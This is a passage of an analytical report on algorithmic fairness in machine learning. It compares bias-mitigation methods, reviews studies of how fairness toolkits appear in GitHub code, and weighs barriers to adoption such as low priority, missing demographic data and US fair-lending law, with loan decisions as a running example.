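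Choosing another method would not have solved this, because five of the eight methods had the smallest gap at least once across the six tasks and these two metrics. Equalized odds post-processing did best on reoffending, but it lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.9% when sex was the protected attribute.

A smaller gap can also hide what happened to each group. The bank could reduce its gap from 0.30 to 0.10 by approving 20 more people from B, or by approving 20 fewer from A, which would help nobody. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects by applying eight methods to 44 tasks with tabular data.

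In the study, gains for disadvantaged groups generally came with losses for privileged ones. The methods produced large increases in disadvantaged groups' approval rates in 38% to 84% of tasks, and large falls in privileged groups' rates in 31% to 63%. Earlier studies of image and text models had found that methods narrowed gaps by lowering results for the privileged group, or for everyone, without helping the disadvantaged group. A practitioner who used results from one type of data to predict results on the other would be wrong about who gains and who loses.

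For image models, the best choice may be to use no fairness method. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared about a dozen methods on seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and skin lesions. They first carefully tuned an ordinary model's settings, such as how fast it learns, and chose the version that worked best across groups. Most fairness methods did not significantly beat this model when judged on both fairness and accuracy. Training on altered copies of the images, a standard technique for improving image models, often improved both.

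Tan and colleagues also found that earlier papers had often neglected such tuning, which can make a new method look good next to a weak comparison. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) notes that most evaluation frameworks cover only a limited set of fairness metrics. Defrance and colleagues add that researchers usually test new methods against a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. A practitioner who wants to compare two methods from 2025 may find no study that includes both.

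More testing would fill some of these gaps, but it can't produce a single ranking. According to Defrance and colleagues, no general leaderboard of mitigation methods can exist because definitions of bias depend so much on the setting. At best, each combination of task, metric and type of data could have its own ranking.

### The case for adjusting thresholds

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports a much simpler pattern. Hardt had helped propose group-specific thresholds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on them. Cruz and Hardt tested such claims with 11,000 models and six datasets, most of which were large samples from US census surveys.

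They argued that earlier comparisons had made two mistakes. The first was to compare methods that started from different models, so a better underlying model could be mistaken for a better fairness method. The second was to hold the methods to different standards. Researchers usually set thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, which reduces accuracy the most, while they allowed the rival methods to leave a small gap.

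To correct the first mistake, they used a step they call "unprocessing", which sets each trained model's thresholds purely for accuracy, even if the model was trained with a fairness method. This showed how good the underlying scores were without the fairness constraint. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds again to get the best accuracy at each permitted gap size.

On each dataset, they compared this adjusted model with 1,000 others, made from 20 combinations of algorithms with 50 settings each. The adjusted model matched or beat all of them at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Training with Agarwal and colleagues' constraint took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model, while adjusting thresholds added little time.

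If this result holds, a team could build the most accurate model it can and then adjust the thresholds, instead of comparing dozens of mitigation methods. The team would still need to try some fairness methods, because on three of the five census datasets the most accurate model had been trained with one. But it would mostly be searching for accuracy, which machine learning teams know how to do.

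The result seems to conflict with the large comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, where equalized odds post-processing was among the methods that most often reduced predictive performance. The likely explanation is that they tested a different version, the one in AI Fairness 360, which randomly changes some of the model's decisions to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt instead adjust the thresholds on the model's scores and can allow a small gap in error rates, such as five percentage points. They note that popular packages lacked an efficient way to do this, so they released their own, error-parity. A bank that ran the AI Fairness 360 version could get poor results and wrongly conclude that adjusting thresholds doesn't work.

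The finding covers only tabular data and equalized odds, so it doesn't show that thresholds are the best way to equalise approval rates or to keep scores calibrated. The smallest dataset had 49,000 records, and a lender with 2,000 might not have enough data to set a reliable threshold for each group. The most serious limit is that group thresholds can only be applied if each applicant's group is known when the decision is made.

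### A lender that can't use any of them

Suppose a lender has bought its loan model from a vendor and can't retrain it. The lender has data on applicants' groups for testing, but its lawyers say it may not use that data when deciding on a loan. It has drawn up a list of nine well-known methods.

| Method | What it does | Why the lender can't use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighing | Gives some training records more weight | Can't retrain |
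| Relabelling | Changes some training labels | Can't retrain |
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds artificial training records to balance the groups | Can't retrain |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters people's data, depending on their group | Can't retrain or use the group |
| Training constraint | Limits the gap during training | Can't retrain |
| Adversarial debiasing | Penalises predictions that reveal the group | Can't retrain |
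| Equalized odds post-processing | Changes some decisions in each group | Can't use the group |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Does the same, starting from calibrated scores | Can't use the group |
| Reject option classification | Favours the disadvantaged group in borderline cases | Can't use the group |

Either constraint alone would leave the lender with several options, but together they rule out all nine. To discover this, the lender has to find out what each method needs at the moment of decision. A label such as "post-processing" doesn't include that information, and toolkit documentation doesn't always state it clearly.

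A wider search might turn up FairMask, which replaces each person's recorded protected attribute with a guess based on their other data. It requires neither retraining the model nor knowing the person's real group. But it would do nothing if the vendor's model doesn't use the attribute as an input, and the lawyers might object to guessing someone's race as strongly as to recording it. Its results also vary by dataset. In tests by Li and colleagues, it halved the gap in approval rates between the sexes on the reoffending data, from 0.284 to 0.142, but barely changed it on the income data, from 0.181 to 0.176.

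The lender's best option may be to negotiate with the vendor. If the vendor agreed to retrain the model without the group as an input, five of the nine methods would become possible: reweighing, relabelling, Fair-SMOTE, the training constraint and adversarial debiasing. The lender could also buy a different model, or have staff review borderline refusals.

### Counting the runs

A lender that builds its own model and is allowed to use group membership has the opposite problem, because all nine methods are available. Since nobody can say in advance which will work best, it has to try them. For example, it might consider three types of model, test five settings for each method, and repeat every test with ten random seeds, each of which splits the data differently.

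9 methods × 3 models × 5 settings × 10 seeds = 1,350 runs

The ten seeds match the ten splits that Friedler and colleagues used. With the 50 repeats that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used, the total would be 6,750 runs. The lender should also test ordinary models without a fairness method, since they did so well on images, which adds 150 runs. The actual workload would be somewhat smaller, because some methods have few settings to adjust and the three post-processing methods can reuse the ordinary models.

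If each run took ten minutes, 1,350 runs would take one computer more than nine days. This would still be feasible, because the lender could rent more computers, and a coding agent could write the code and run the whole comparison with little supervision.

Interpreting the results would be harder. After averaging over the ten seeds, the lender would have 135 combinations of method, model and setting to compare. Even if all 135 were equally good, a typical random error of two percentage points in each measured gap would make the best-looking combination appear about five points better than the average. The lender should therefore set aside some data at the start and use them only to test the combination it chooses.

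The lender also has to decide what "best" means before it looks at the results, because the combination with the smallest gap in approval rates may not be the one with the smallest equal opportunity gap, and both may be too inaccurate to use.

### Language models

Language models add more interventions to choose from, even for ordinary loan decisions. A bank can describe an applicant in words, show the model a few past cases and ask whether the new applicant will repay. Li and colleagues tested eight ways of making such predictions fairer, mostly by changing which 16 past cases went into the prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared these methods with the eight conventional ones.

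The conventional methods were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons and also more accurate overall. Testing four stronger models, including GPT-5, did not change this conclusion. More capable models released since then might do better. For now, a bank with tabular data has little reason to replace its loan model with a language model for the sake of fairness.

The language model's fairness also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. Two of the eight methods used the same search procedure and took all their examples from the disadvantaged group, but half of the examples had a good outcome in one method and all of them did in the other. In predictions of reoffending, the half-and-half prompt gave a gap of 0.609 between racial groups, and the all-good prompt gave a gap of 0.111. In predictions of credit default, the half-and-half prompt was fairer, with a gap of 0.018 between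 the sexes, compared with 0.087 for the all-good prompt.

Earlier papers had reported better results for such methods, partly because they often used test data with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced test data to the natural mix, the average gaps grew by between 36% and 138%, depending on the metric. A bank's real applicants won't arrive in equal numbers, so results on balanced data would be too optimistic.

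All these tests use the language model as a classifier. Tan and colleagues did the same with models that handle both images and text. They asked questions such as whether the person in a photo had wavy hair and told the model to answer yes or no, which let them use the same metrics as for any other classifier. Larger models were not reliably fairer.

Most people use language models to write, and written text has no approval rate to compare across groups. Suppose a bank uses a model to write to applicants it has refused. To test for bias, the bank generates 500 pairs of letters, changing only the applicant's name so that it suggests group A in one letter and group B in the other. The bank could then compare the letters on many different measures.

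| What the bank measures | Letters to A | Letters to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains insulting language | 0% | 0% |
| Invites the applicant to apply again | 60% | 45% |
| Explains the main reason for refusal | 82% | 81% |

These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is general. The bank would find the bias only if someone thought to count the invitations to apply again. A ready-made test for toxic language would miss it, and a filter for toxic language would not reduce it. Before the bank can compare remedies, it has to decide which harms matter and find or build a benchmark for them.

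Existing tools may not help practitioners much in predicting which intervention will work. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI tools and guidelines were still poorly tailored to particular applications, industries and ways of working. For example, a general benchmark for bias in language models probably won't cover loan refusal letters, so a bank may have to write its own.

This multiplies the work of comparing remedies. The bank could rewrite the prompt, filter the letters or train the model further, and would have to check each remedy against every harm it has decided to measure. A prompt that equalises invitations to apply again might worsen the explanations, and the bank would notice only if it measured both.

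## How are fairness toolkits used in open-source code?

In public code, fairness toolkits appear mostly in research and teaching material. The few applied projects that use one tend to measure bias without trying to reduce it. This evidence comes from repository mining, the analysis of code and its history on public sites such as GitHub to study software practice. Unlike interviews, this method doesn't depend on volunteers or on what people remember about their own habits. But code doesn't record why a developer wrote it, and researchers can't see companies' private code.

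Two teams searched GitHub in March 2025. Cannavale and colleagues followed a small set of projects over time. Das and colleagues examined a larger set and also analysed what people wrote on the libraries' GitHub pages.

### From 1,096 repositories to 20

Cannavale and colleagues started from the toolkits named in earlier studies and kept those that developers can call from their Python code. This ruled out Google's What-If Tool, which people mostly use by exploring charts. They later added one toolkit from Google, bringing the total to seven: AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, Aequitas, Themis-ML, FairML, audit-AI and TensorFlow Model Remediation.

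They then searched for import statements, the lines that load a package into a program, and found 1,096 repositories. Two researchers independently classified each one from its description, folders and code comments.

| Type of repository | Share | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication package for a research paper | 25.1% | 275 |
| Academic or educational | 23.6% | 258 |
| Fairness tool | 10.5% | 115 |
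| General machine learning tool | 7.7% | 84 |
| Applied machine learning project | 2.8% | 31 |
| Toy project | 2.3% | 25 |
| Copy of a fairness toolkit | 1.4% | 15 |
| Other | 8.7% | 95 |
| Unclassified | 18.0% | 197 |

(The published counts add up to 1,095.)

The team started with 31 applied projects and removed six copies of one project, a near-duplicate, a project that appeared twice and two that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or sample code. That should leave 21, but the paper lists 20.

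Of the repositories that use a fairness toolkit, 2.8% are applied projects. Calculating the share of applied projects that use a toolkit would require a count of all applied machine learning projects on GitHub. The closest figure in the paper is GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 public AI projects in 2024. Even all 1,096 toolkit-using repositories would be less than 1% of that, although GitHub probably defines an AI project differently.

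The number of applied projects is somewhat uncertain because of the unclassified repositories, which had no description, a description in a language other than English, or no clear purpose. If one in ten of them were applied projects, the number would rise from 31 to about 51, which would still be small.

### Measuring and mitigating

Cannavale and colleagues wanted to know whether the 20 projects used toolkits to measure bias or to mitigate it. Two of the researchers listed the fairness functions in each toolkit's documentation. They labelled a function as measuring if it calculates a metric or draws a chart, and as mitigating if it changes the data, the training or the outputs. The whole team reviewed the doubtful cases.

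A program then looked for calls, the places where a project's code runs one of these functions. It analysed the structure of the code, so a function's name in a comment didn't count. It also compared each file before and after every commit to identify which calls had been added or removed.

The program didn't count calls made under an alias. For example, a developer can import AdversarialDebiasing as AD and then write only AD. The counts are therefore minimums, and the team didn't test how many calls the program missed.

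| | Measuring | Mitigating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls in the latest code | 99 (93.4%) | 7 (6.6%) |
| First appearance | Often in a project's first commit | One to two years after the matching metrics |
| Median time in the code | About 620 days | 140 days |
| Range for the middle half | About 350 to 900 days | About 50 to 180 days |

*Fairness Set and Forgotten* found that developers rarely changed either kind of code once it was in place. They also used a narrow part of the toolkits. Of the 106 calls, 50 were to Fairlearn's metrics, 27 were to the metrics in AI Fairness 360's newer, scikit-learn-compatible interface, and only seven were to the older interface's metrics. This fits with interviews in which practitioners said they preferred familiar software.

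Counting calls exaggerates the gap between measuring and mitigating bias. Suppose the bank checks its loan model with four metrics, for both sex and race, before and after reweighing. If its developers write each check separately, the code has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 measuring calls and one mitigating call. About 94% of the calls would then be for measuring, almost exactly the share in the study, even though the bank did try to reduce bias. Counting projects avoids this problem. Mitigation appeared in four of the 20 projects.

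The figures for timing are harder to trust. Only one of the 20 projects has a history longer than 620 days, and in half of them the first and last commits are at most ten weeks apart. The median of 620 days must therefore come mainly from that one project or from counting days after a project had stopped, but the paper doesn't explain which.

The finding that mitigation appeared a year after metrics has a similar problem. Only three of the projects lasted more than a year, so at least one of the four with mitigation can't have added it a year after its metrics. The researchers probably compared when each part of a toolkit first appeared anywhere in the sample, which wouldn't show that a typical team measures bias first and waits a year before trying to reduce it.

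### Coursework among the 20 projects

Many of the 20 "applied" projects look like student work. Two have the course code IE7374 in their names, and one also includes "Fall2024-G9", presumably for group nine. The last commit to both was on 10 December 2024. Five other projects had their last commit on 9 or 10 December, and a shared deadline seems the most likely explanation. In all, ten of the 20 projects began and ended between September and December 2024.

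Student projects arguably belong in the classification's academic category, but a stock-price predictor built for a grade can be hard to distinguish from any other small project.

The only long-lived project is KServe, a platform for running trained models, with more than 4,000 GitHub stars. It arguably belongs among the general machine learning tools, because the team defines that category to include software for managing models. KServe's fairness code is presumably a feature for its users, so it doesn't show that anyone checked a particular model for bias. Without KServe and the seven projects that stopped in the same two days, 12 projects remain, none with more than one star.

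This strengthens the paper's finding that few public applied projects use fairness toolkits, because the real number is probably below 20, but it weakens the finding about how practitioners use them. A student whose assignment requires a bias check has good reason to calculate a metric but little reason to maintain the code after getting a grade.

We can't infer much about companies from either finding. A lender has no reason to publish its loan model, so even a bank that ran Fairlearn every night would be missing from the sample. The 2026 review of industry studies found that many recent participants already used toolkits at work. This is consistent with low use on GitHub, because the two kinds of research cover different people.

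### A larger sample from the same site

Das and colleagues searched for 13 libraries, including five of the seven toolkits above, and found 1,885 repositories. They removed the many that never used the library or used unrelated software with the same name. They also removed applied projects with only one contributor, which left 204.

Two of the researchers labelled each repository by its purpose. Learning and exploration accounted for 144 repositories, or 71%, and tutorials on reducing bias were the largest group among these. The other 60 dealt with what the researchers call real-world problems. Credit approval and monitoring services were the most common, and others included predicting which patients would stay in HIV care and detecting the risk of corruption in public contracts.

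The 29% share of real-world projects seems to conflict with the 2.8% that Cannavale and colleagues found, partly because the two studies used different definitions. Das and colleagues counted software for building and running models as real-world use, whereas Cannavale and colleagues put such tools in a separate category.

The two "real-world" projects that the paper describes in detail both look like coursework. One examines the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police, and its repository name, CE888-7-SP, resembles a university module code. The other predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and a comment in its code reads like an exercise question: "Is there significant bias in your model for either race or gender?" The search also covered only ordinary Python files and left out notebooks, which teachers often use, so the true share of learning projects is probably above 71%.

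Only ten of the 60 projects called a ready-made fairness metric that compares groups, such as demographic parity. Fifty used supporting functions, such as counts of false positives. None used a metric for individuals or for combinations of characteristics such as race and sex.

A supporting function can be enough to measure fairness. The bank could use one to count the repayers it refuses in each group, then calculate the equal opportunity difference itself. But a supporting function may have nothing to do with fairness. In one repository, the only call the researchers show from Google's Fairness Indicators library converts a file of comments into another format. Anyone searching for code that uses the library would still count this repository.

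The paper's percentages imply that 22 of the 60 projects (37%) used a mitigation method, compared with 4 of 20 (20%) in the smaller study. The studies don't necessarily disagree, because even if the 20 projects had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true share of about 6% to 44%.

In-processing was the most common kind of mitigation. Post-processing was the least common, although one post-processing method, adjusting thresholds, did very well in Cruz and Hardt's tests. Projects on credit approval used methods from all three stages, so their developers don't seem to have settled on a standard choice.

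Use of the libraries grew over time, but Das and colleagues point out that machine learning on GitHub grew too. The share of projects that use a fairness library may therefore not have risen. Their data on changes in the use of particular metrics and methods end in October 2022.

### What a call leaves out

Suppose one line of the bank's code calculates the demographic parity difference. A data scientist may have compared several metrics and chosen this one because the bank's repayment records were unreliable. But the same line could also come from a tutorial, a coding assistant or a manager's request for "some kind of fairness check". The line looks the same in each case, so a reader can't tell from it whether anybody considered the choice of metric.

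Developers seldom explain why they chose a fairness metric or method in their commit messages, the short notes they attach to code changes. Cannavale and colleagues analysed the messages for 128 commits that changed a project's use of a toolkit. The largest group, with 35 messages, was about updating a model or its features. Another 32 were about adding files, typically with a message like "Add files via upload", and only 16 were mainly about adding bias detection. The lack of explanation doesn't prove that developers hadn't thought about their choices.

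Code sometimes shows that a developer compared fairness interventions. One credit-scoring repository in the study by Das and colleagues runs prejudice remover at eight strengths, then tries two post-processing methods on each of five types of model. The excerpt doesn't show which version the developer preferred, or whether a lender ever used it.

A call to a metric also can't show that bias fell, because calculating a gap doesn't change it. Neither team ran the projects' code to see how large the gaps were. A developer may reasonably do nothing about a one-point gap, but ignoring a 30-point gap would be much harder to defend. Both cases would be counted as measuring without mitigating.

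Developers can also reduce bias without calling a mitigation method. In the loan example, the bank could close the equal opportunity gap with one line of ordinary code that lowers the cut-off for group B from 60 to 52, but a search for toolkit calls would not find it. Such a search would also miss teams that collected more data, the most common remedy in Holstein and colleagues' survey.

A call to a mitigation method doesn't prove that bias fell. In tests by Li and colleagues, adversarial debiasing widened both gaps between the sexes on the reoffending data. Developers may also delete a call for reasons other than failed mitigation. The bank could calculate weights with reweighing, save them and delete the call, then keep using the weights to train its models. A call that stays in the code for years may depend on one of the many toolkits that Mim found inactive.

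To find out whether an intervention worked, researchers would have to test the model on the same data before and after the change and compare the results. Cannavale and colleagues suggest this kind of work as a next step.

### What people ask about the libraries

GitHub projects also have issue pages, where people report bugs, ask questions and suggest changes. Das and colleagues collected 989 issues and 3,223 comments from 11 of their 13 libraries; the other two had none. They used an algorithm to group the texts by the words in them, read samples from each group, and combined the groups into ten topics.

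These discussions are a poor guide to how hard it is to choose a library, because most people who post have already chosen one. A data scientist who compared libraries and gave up would have little reason to open an issue. Many of the posts also come from the libraries' own developers, and Fairlearn alone accounts for more than half of the discussions.

The most common topic was using datasets (33%), including errors when loading them. Requests for opinions came next (20%), followed by questions about selecting and preparing a model's features (12%). One person asked how to use several sensitive features together, and another had trouble installing AI Fairness 360 on a particular operating system.

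Das and colleagues conclude that developers struggle to understand what fairness means in a given context. This may well be true, but their counts provide little support for it. They group datasets, opinions and the meaning of fairness into one category, which makes up 55% of the discussions. Datasets and opinions alone make up about 53%, leaving roughly 2% for the meaning of fairness. Questions about which metric to use belong to another category, which makes up less than 10%.

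Some of the requests for opinions may also concern fairness. The researchers write that people often asked which metrics to use or which problems to look for. But the researchers' examples for this topic are about maintaining the library, such as whether Fairlearn should depend on another package or include its own version of the code.

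## Is the difficulty of choosing the main barrier to adoption?

The difficulty of choosing is probably not the main barrier for most teams. Many never reach the point of choosing, because nobody has given them the job or the time, and others lack the data that fairness metrics need. The difficulty is a bigger barrier for teams that have a duty to act, although legal worries and small losses in accuracy hold them back too. Nobody has measured how much each barrier reduces adoption, and the two surveys that come closest had no questions about searching for interventions or comparing them.

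### Usefulness and habit

*From Expectation to Habit* used a survey to test a standard model of why people adopt new technology. In this model, people use a tool mainly because they intend to. Their intention depends on whether they expect the tool to help them at work, find it easy to use, enjoy it, have the support they need, and think people who matter to them want them to use it. Habit strengthens the intention, and both habit and support can also affect use directly. The survey left out price because most fairness toolkits are free.

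The researchers recruited 181 people with programming skills through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Respondents rated statements about each factor on a seven-point scale and said how often they used fairness toolkits. The researchers then estimated how strongly each factor predicted intention or use, with the other factors held constant. For example, the coefficient of 0.465 means that someone who scored one standard deviation higher on expected usefulness tended to score 0.465 standard deviations higher on intention.

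| Factor | Link to intention | Direct link to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected usefulness | 0.465* | Not in the model |
| Habit | 0.323* | 0.543* |
| Support and resources | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Ease of use | 0.056 | Not in the model |
| Other people's views | 0.011 | Not in the model |
| Enjoyment | −0.067 | Not in the model |
| Intention | | 0.161* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The 0.543 may be a misprint for 0.453, which fits the other statistics in its row better. Habit would still be the strongest predictor of use.)

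Neither ease of use nor support made a significant difference, which seems to count against a lack of support from employers as the main barrier. The result doesn't rule out the difficulty of choosing, because a tool that is easy to use can still be hard to choose. A data scientist might find Fairlearn easy to use after spending a week deciding whether to use it, and no factor in the model covers the time spent deciding.

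The survey also missed many of the people who found choosing hardest. Its title made clear that it was about adopting fairness toolkits, and the researchers prioritized people who were very familiar with fairness and its toolkits at work. Someone who had looked at four toolkits and given up would have been less likely to take part than someone who used one every week.

Even within this group, the result for ease of use is imprecise, with a margin of error from about −0.12 to 0.23, so a modest effect is possible. Difficulty in choosing could also show up as low expected usefulness. A data scientist who can't tell which of 15 mitigation methods would work on a bank's loan model could reasonably expect little from the toolkit that contains them.

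The result for habit is even harder to interpret. People who use a toolkit every week will say that using it has become a habit, so the strong link between habit and use doesn't show that habit causes use. Habit also can't explain why anybody uses a toolkit for the first time. An employer's requirement could. The researchers asked whether respondents' companies required toolkits, but the paper doesn't report how the answers related to use.

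### Which practices people say they use

A second survey by some of the same researchers, *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2025), covered more than toolkits. They took 28 practices from the research literature, such as balancing the training data between groups or interviewing people about what a fair system should do. They then asked practitioners to rate each practice's impact on fairness, how often it is applied and how much effort it takes.

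Rating all 28 practices would have taken too long, so the researchers split them into three questionnaires of nine or ten. After removing unsuitable answers, they had 155 responses, or about 50 for each practice. They used an algorithm to group practices whose ratings followed similar patterns.

| What people rated | Higher ratings | Middling ratings | No agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 4 | 12 | 12 |
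| Effort | 3 "high" to "very high", 12 "average" to "high" | 0 | 12 |
| Impact | 28, in three groups | 0 | 0 |

(The published effort groups add up to 27.)

The four practices that scored highest on frequency all concern data preparation: balancing the data, searching it for signs of discrimination, transforming it to meet fairness constraints, and a training technique meant to represent disadvantaged groups better. Practices for testing and validating a finished model scored lower, even though respondents thought they had a substantial impact.

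Voria and colleagues suggest that practitioners may favour practices that take little effort, but familiarity seems a better explanation, because machine learning teams have to prepare data anyway. In their own grouping, at least three of the four most frequent practices fall into the two groups with the higher effort ratings, and one is among the three most demanding of all. Familiarity would also fit Holstein and colleagues' finding that collecting more data was the most common remedy.

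The ratings are weak evidence about actual use. The researchers wanted to know how often practitioners apply a practice "or are willing to" apply it, which combines use with willingness. Each practice came with a description and an example, so people could rate it without having used it. This may be why fewer than 5% of the answers were "I have no idea", a surprisingly low share given how little practitioners knew about fairness in other studies.

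In this survey, "effort" meant the difficulty of fitting a practice into existing work, so the survey also didn't measure the effort of choosing one. Voria and colleagues suggest that people may neglect practices they consider effective because of limited resources, lack of awareness or weak organisational support. These are sensible guesses, but the questionnaire didn't test them.

### When nobody has time for fairness

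In the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and managers who assign engineers to the main product instead. Product teams often set the schedule, leaving time for only a superficial bias check. Managers may resist requests for more time if the work would delay a launch or cost money.

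Adoption is harder at startups. Their staff often recognise that they should test for bias, but the company is trying to survive and has no dedicated team to do it. Even at larger companies, some practitioners avoid responsible AI work because other work comes with more resources.

If the bank's data scientists have two days before a launch and nobody has asked them to check for bias, they are unlikely to open a toolkit at all, so a better way of choosing between toolkits would make little difference to them.

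However, the count of 120 papers doesn't show that low priority is the main barrier. More than 120 papers in the same review also report a lack of knowledge and training, so at least 81 of the 161 report both barriers. More than 100 describe the available interventions as too abstract to apply. The review calls weak organisational support "perhaps the most salient challenge", but it also cites surveys in which a lack of knowledge often came first. The counts also give a paper that mentions a barrier in passing the same weight as one that finds it decisive.

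The two explanations also overlap in practice. de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, interviewed 22 professionals from four AI projects. One interviewee described a team that kept going back to the research literature for other models and solutions when bias appeared, while the client asked, "Okay, but what about the software?" The search took time that the client didn't want to pay for. Either a quicker search or a more patient client might have solved the problem, so blaming only the search or only the client would be arbitrary.

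### Measuring gaps without knowing who is in which group

Other teams have the time and the will but lack data on protected attributes. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn had committed to fair AI and had engineers to work on it, but knew the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members. These members had answered a voluntary survey and may differ from those who didn't.

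The team first tried to correct for this difference statistically. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias but did not reliably show its size, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. The team also considered storing race data with random errors added to protect people's privacy, but decided not to keep such records at all.

It settled on estimating race from surname and location, using US census tables. The method, known as BISG, gives each person a set of probabilities instead of a label. A metric then has to count people in fractions:

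Approval rate in B = sum of P(B) for approved applicants ÷ sum of P(B) for all applicants

Suppose a bank has four applicants whose probabilities of belonging to group B are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it rejects only the first. The estimated approval rate is 1.1 ÷ 2.0 = 0.55 for B and 1.9 ÷ 2.0 = 0.95 for A, a gap of −0.40. If the first two applicants really belong to B and the others to A, the true gap is −0.50. With thousands of applicants, the estimate would vary less, but it could still be systematically too small or too large.

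LinkedIn also wanted to prevent anyone from looking up an individual's estimated race, so one team holds the race estimates and another holds the AI system's scores. The teams exchange encrypted data, decrypt only the totals for each group, and then delete the individual records. The encryption allows addition but not division or comparison, so the engineers had to build workarounds for ordinary metrics.

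All of this came before any decision about how to reduce bias, and advice on choosing a mitigation method wouldn't have shortened it. A smaller company could use the surname method without the encryption, but it would have to accept the privacy risk and find another solution for characteristics the method doesn't cover, such as disability.

### What happens when the law requires fairness work

US lenders show what changes when fairness work is compulsory. Federal law has banned discrimination in credit for about 50 years, and regulators can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders respond to these rules.

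All the participants from regulated lenders described a dedicated fair lending team. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Another participant saw no regular testing for bias in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if they had to. Lenders worried more about inspections than lawsuits. These are participants' own explanations, and nobody from a small lender took part, but the explanations strongly suggest that a duty to act gets teams past the first barrier.

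Many of these teams then had trouble choosing a metric. Regulators hadn't said which one to use or how large a gap was acceptable. Some lenders compared approval rates, while others compared average scores. One considered a model low-risk if its predictions wouldn't worsen past differences in default rates. Several participants wanted regulators to set a number. When the federal consumer finance regulator published a paper using BISG, many lenders took it as permission to estimate race the same way, so a clear signal from regulators can settle at least some choices.

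Choosing a mitigation method was a different problem, because many lenders believed the law left them few options. US law prohibits "disparate treatment", such as refusing people because of their race, and unjustified "disparate impact", where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group. Many lenders conclude from the first rule that they can't use data on race at any point while building a model, even to reduce a gap between groups. Black and colleagues disagree, but the lenders still follow this interpretation. It would rule out reweighing, training constraints and adversarial debiasing, which all normally use the protected attribute in training.

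Most participants instead described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model.

| Input removed | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 76% |
| Income | 0.24 | 69% |
| Existing debts | 0.29 | 73% |
| Postcode | 0.22 | 75% |

Removing postcode narrows the gap by eight percentage points and lowers accuracy by one point. A lender that accepts a loss of up to two points would adopt this version, but one that accepts no loss would keep the original model. Participants said that many firms were close to this second position. Some modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in a performance score as meaningful. Executives could also reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk. At a firm that accepts no loss, better advice on choosing a method would help only if it led to one that did not reduce accuracy.

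Drop-one can also miss useful changes. If two inputs carry nearly the same information about race, removing only one may barely affect the gap. Several participants considered the method outdated for complex models, so these firms were using it for reasons other than having compared the alternatives and found it best.

Some lenders also separated the people who built a model from the people who tested it, to keep race data away from the builders. One engineer described builders who had to change a model without seeing the test results, so they didn't know what to change. A toolkit can't solve that problem unless the firm lets the right people use it.

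Other lenders had found that the same law left them more options. One trained many candidate models and used demographic data only to compare the finished versions, an approach its lawyers accepted. Another used a form of adversarial training and found it much more effective than drop-one. The lack of official guidance therefore allowed some teams to experiment, while others did just enough to satisfy an inspector.

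The legal duty can weaken. After the interviews, the consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the main credit discrimination law, although courts have consistently found that the law itself covers disparate impact.

A recent change to the European Union's AI Act eased a legal barrier to testing for bias, but it also gave some companies longer before they have a duty to test. The change, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It gives companies a broader legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as data on race, to find and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists conditions for high-risk systems: the use must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient, and the company must protect the data and delete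 them once it has corrected the bias. The change also postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

### Which barrier stops which team

These barriers come one after another, so which one matters depends on how far a team has got.

| Team's situation | What stops it first | Would an easier choice help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No duty to act and no time | Nobody starts | Very little |
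| Willing, but has no data on groups | It can't measure a gap | Not yet |
| Legal duty, but cautious lawyers and managers | Few methods are acceptable | With metrics, yes; with methods, only a little |
| Duty, data and permission to use them | Choosing and testing | Yes |

Because of this order, asking teams what stopped them can be misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 teams have no duty or time to work on fairness. Of the other 40, half lack data on groups or are not allowed to use it. Of the remaining 20, half give up while choosing an intervention and half adopt one.

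If a survey asked the 90 other teams what had stopped them, 60 would blame a lack of priority or time, 20 would blame data or the law, and only ten would blame the choice. Choosing matters more than those counts suggest, because making it easy for everyone would double adoption from ten teams to 20. Solving only the data and legal problems would also double it, although twice as many teams would blame them. Giving all 100 teams the duty and time would raise adoption to 25, if the new teams had the same success as the old ones. Making the choice easy as well would raise it to 50.

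The numbers are invented, but real studies have the same problem. A study of ordinary developers will mostly find teams that never started, while a study of fair lending specialists will find teams that stall later. Either result can be accurate for the study's participants but wrong for practitioners in general. Participants may also find it easier to blame a manager's priorities than to admit they didn't understand the metrics.

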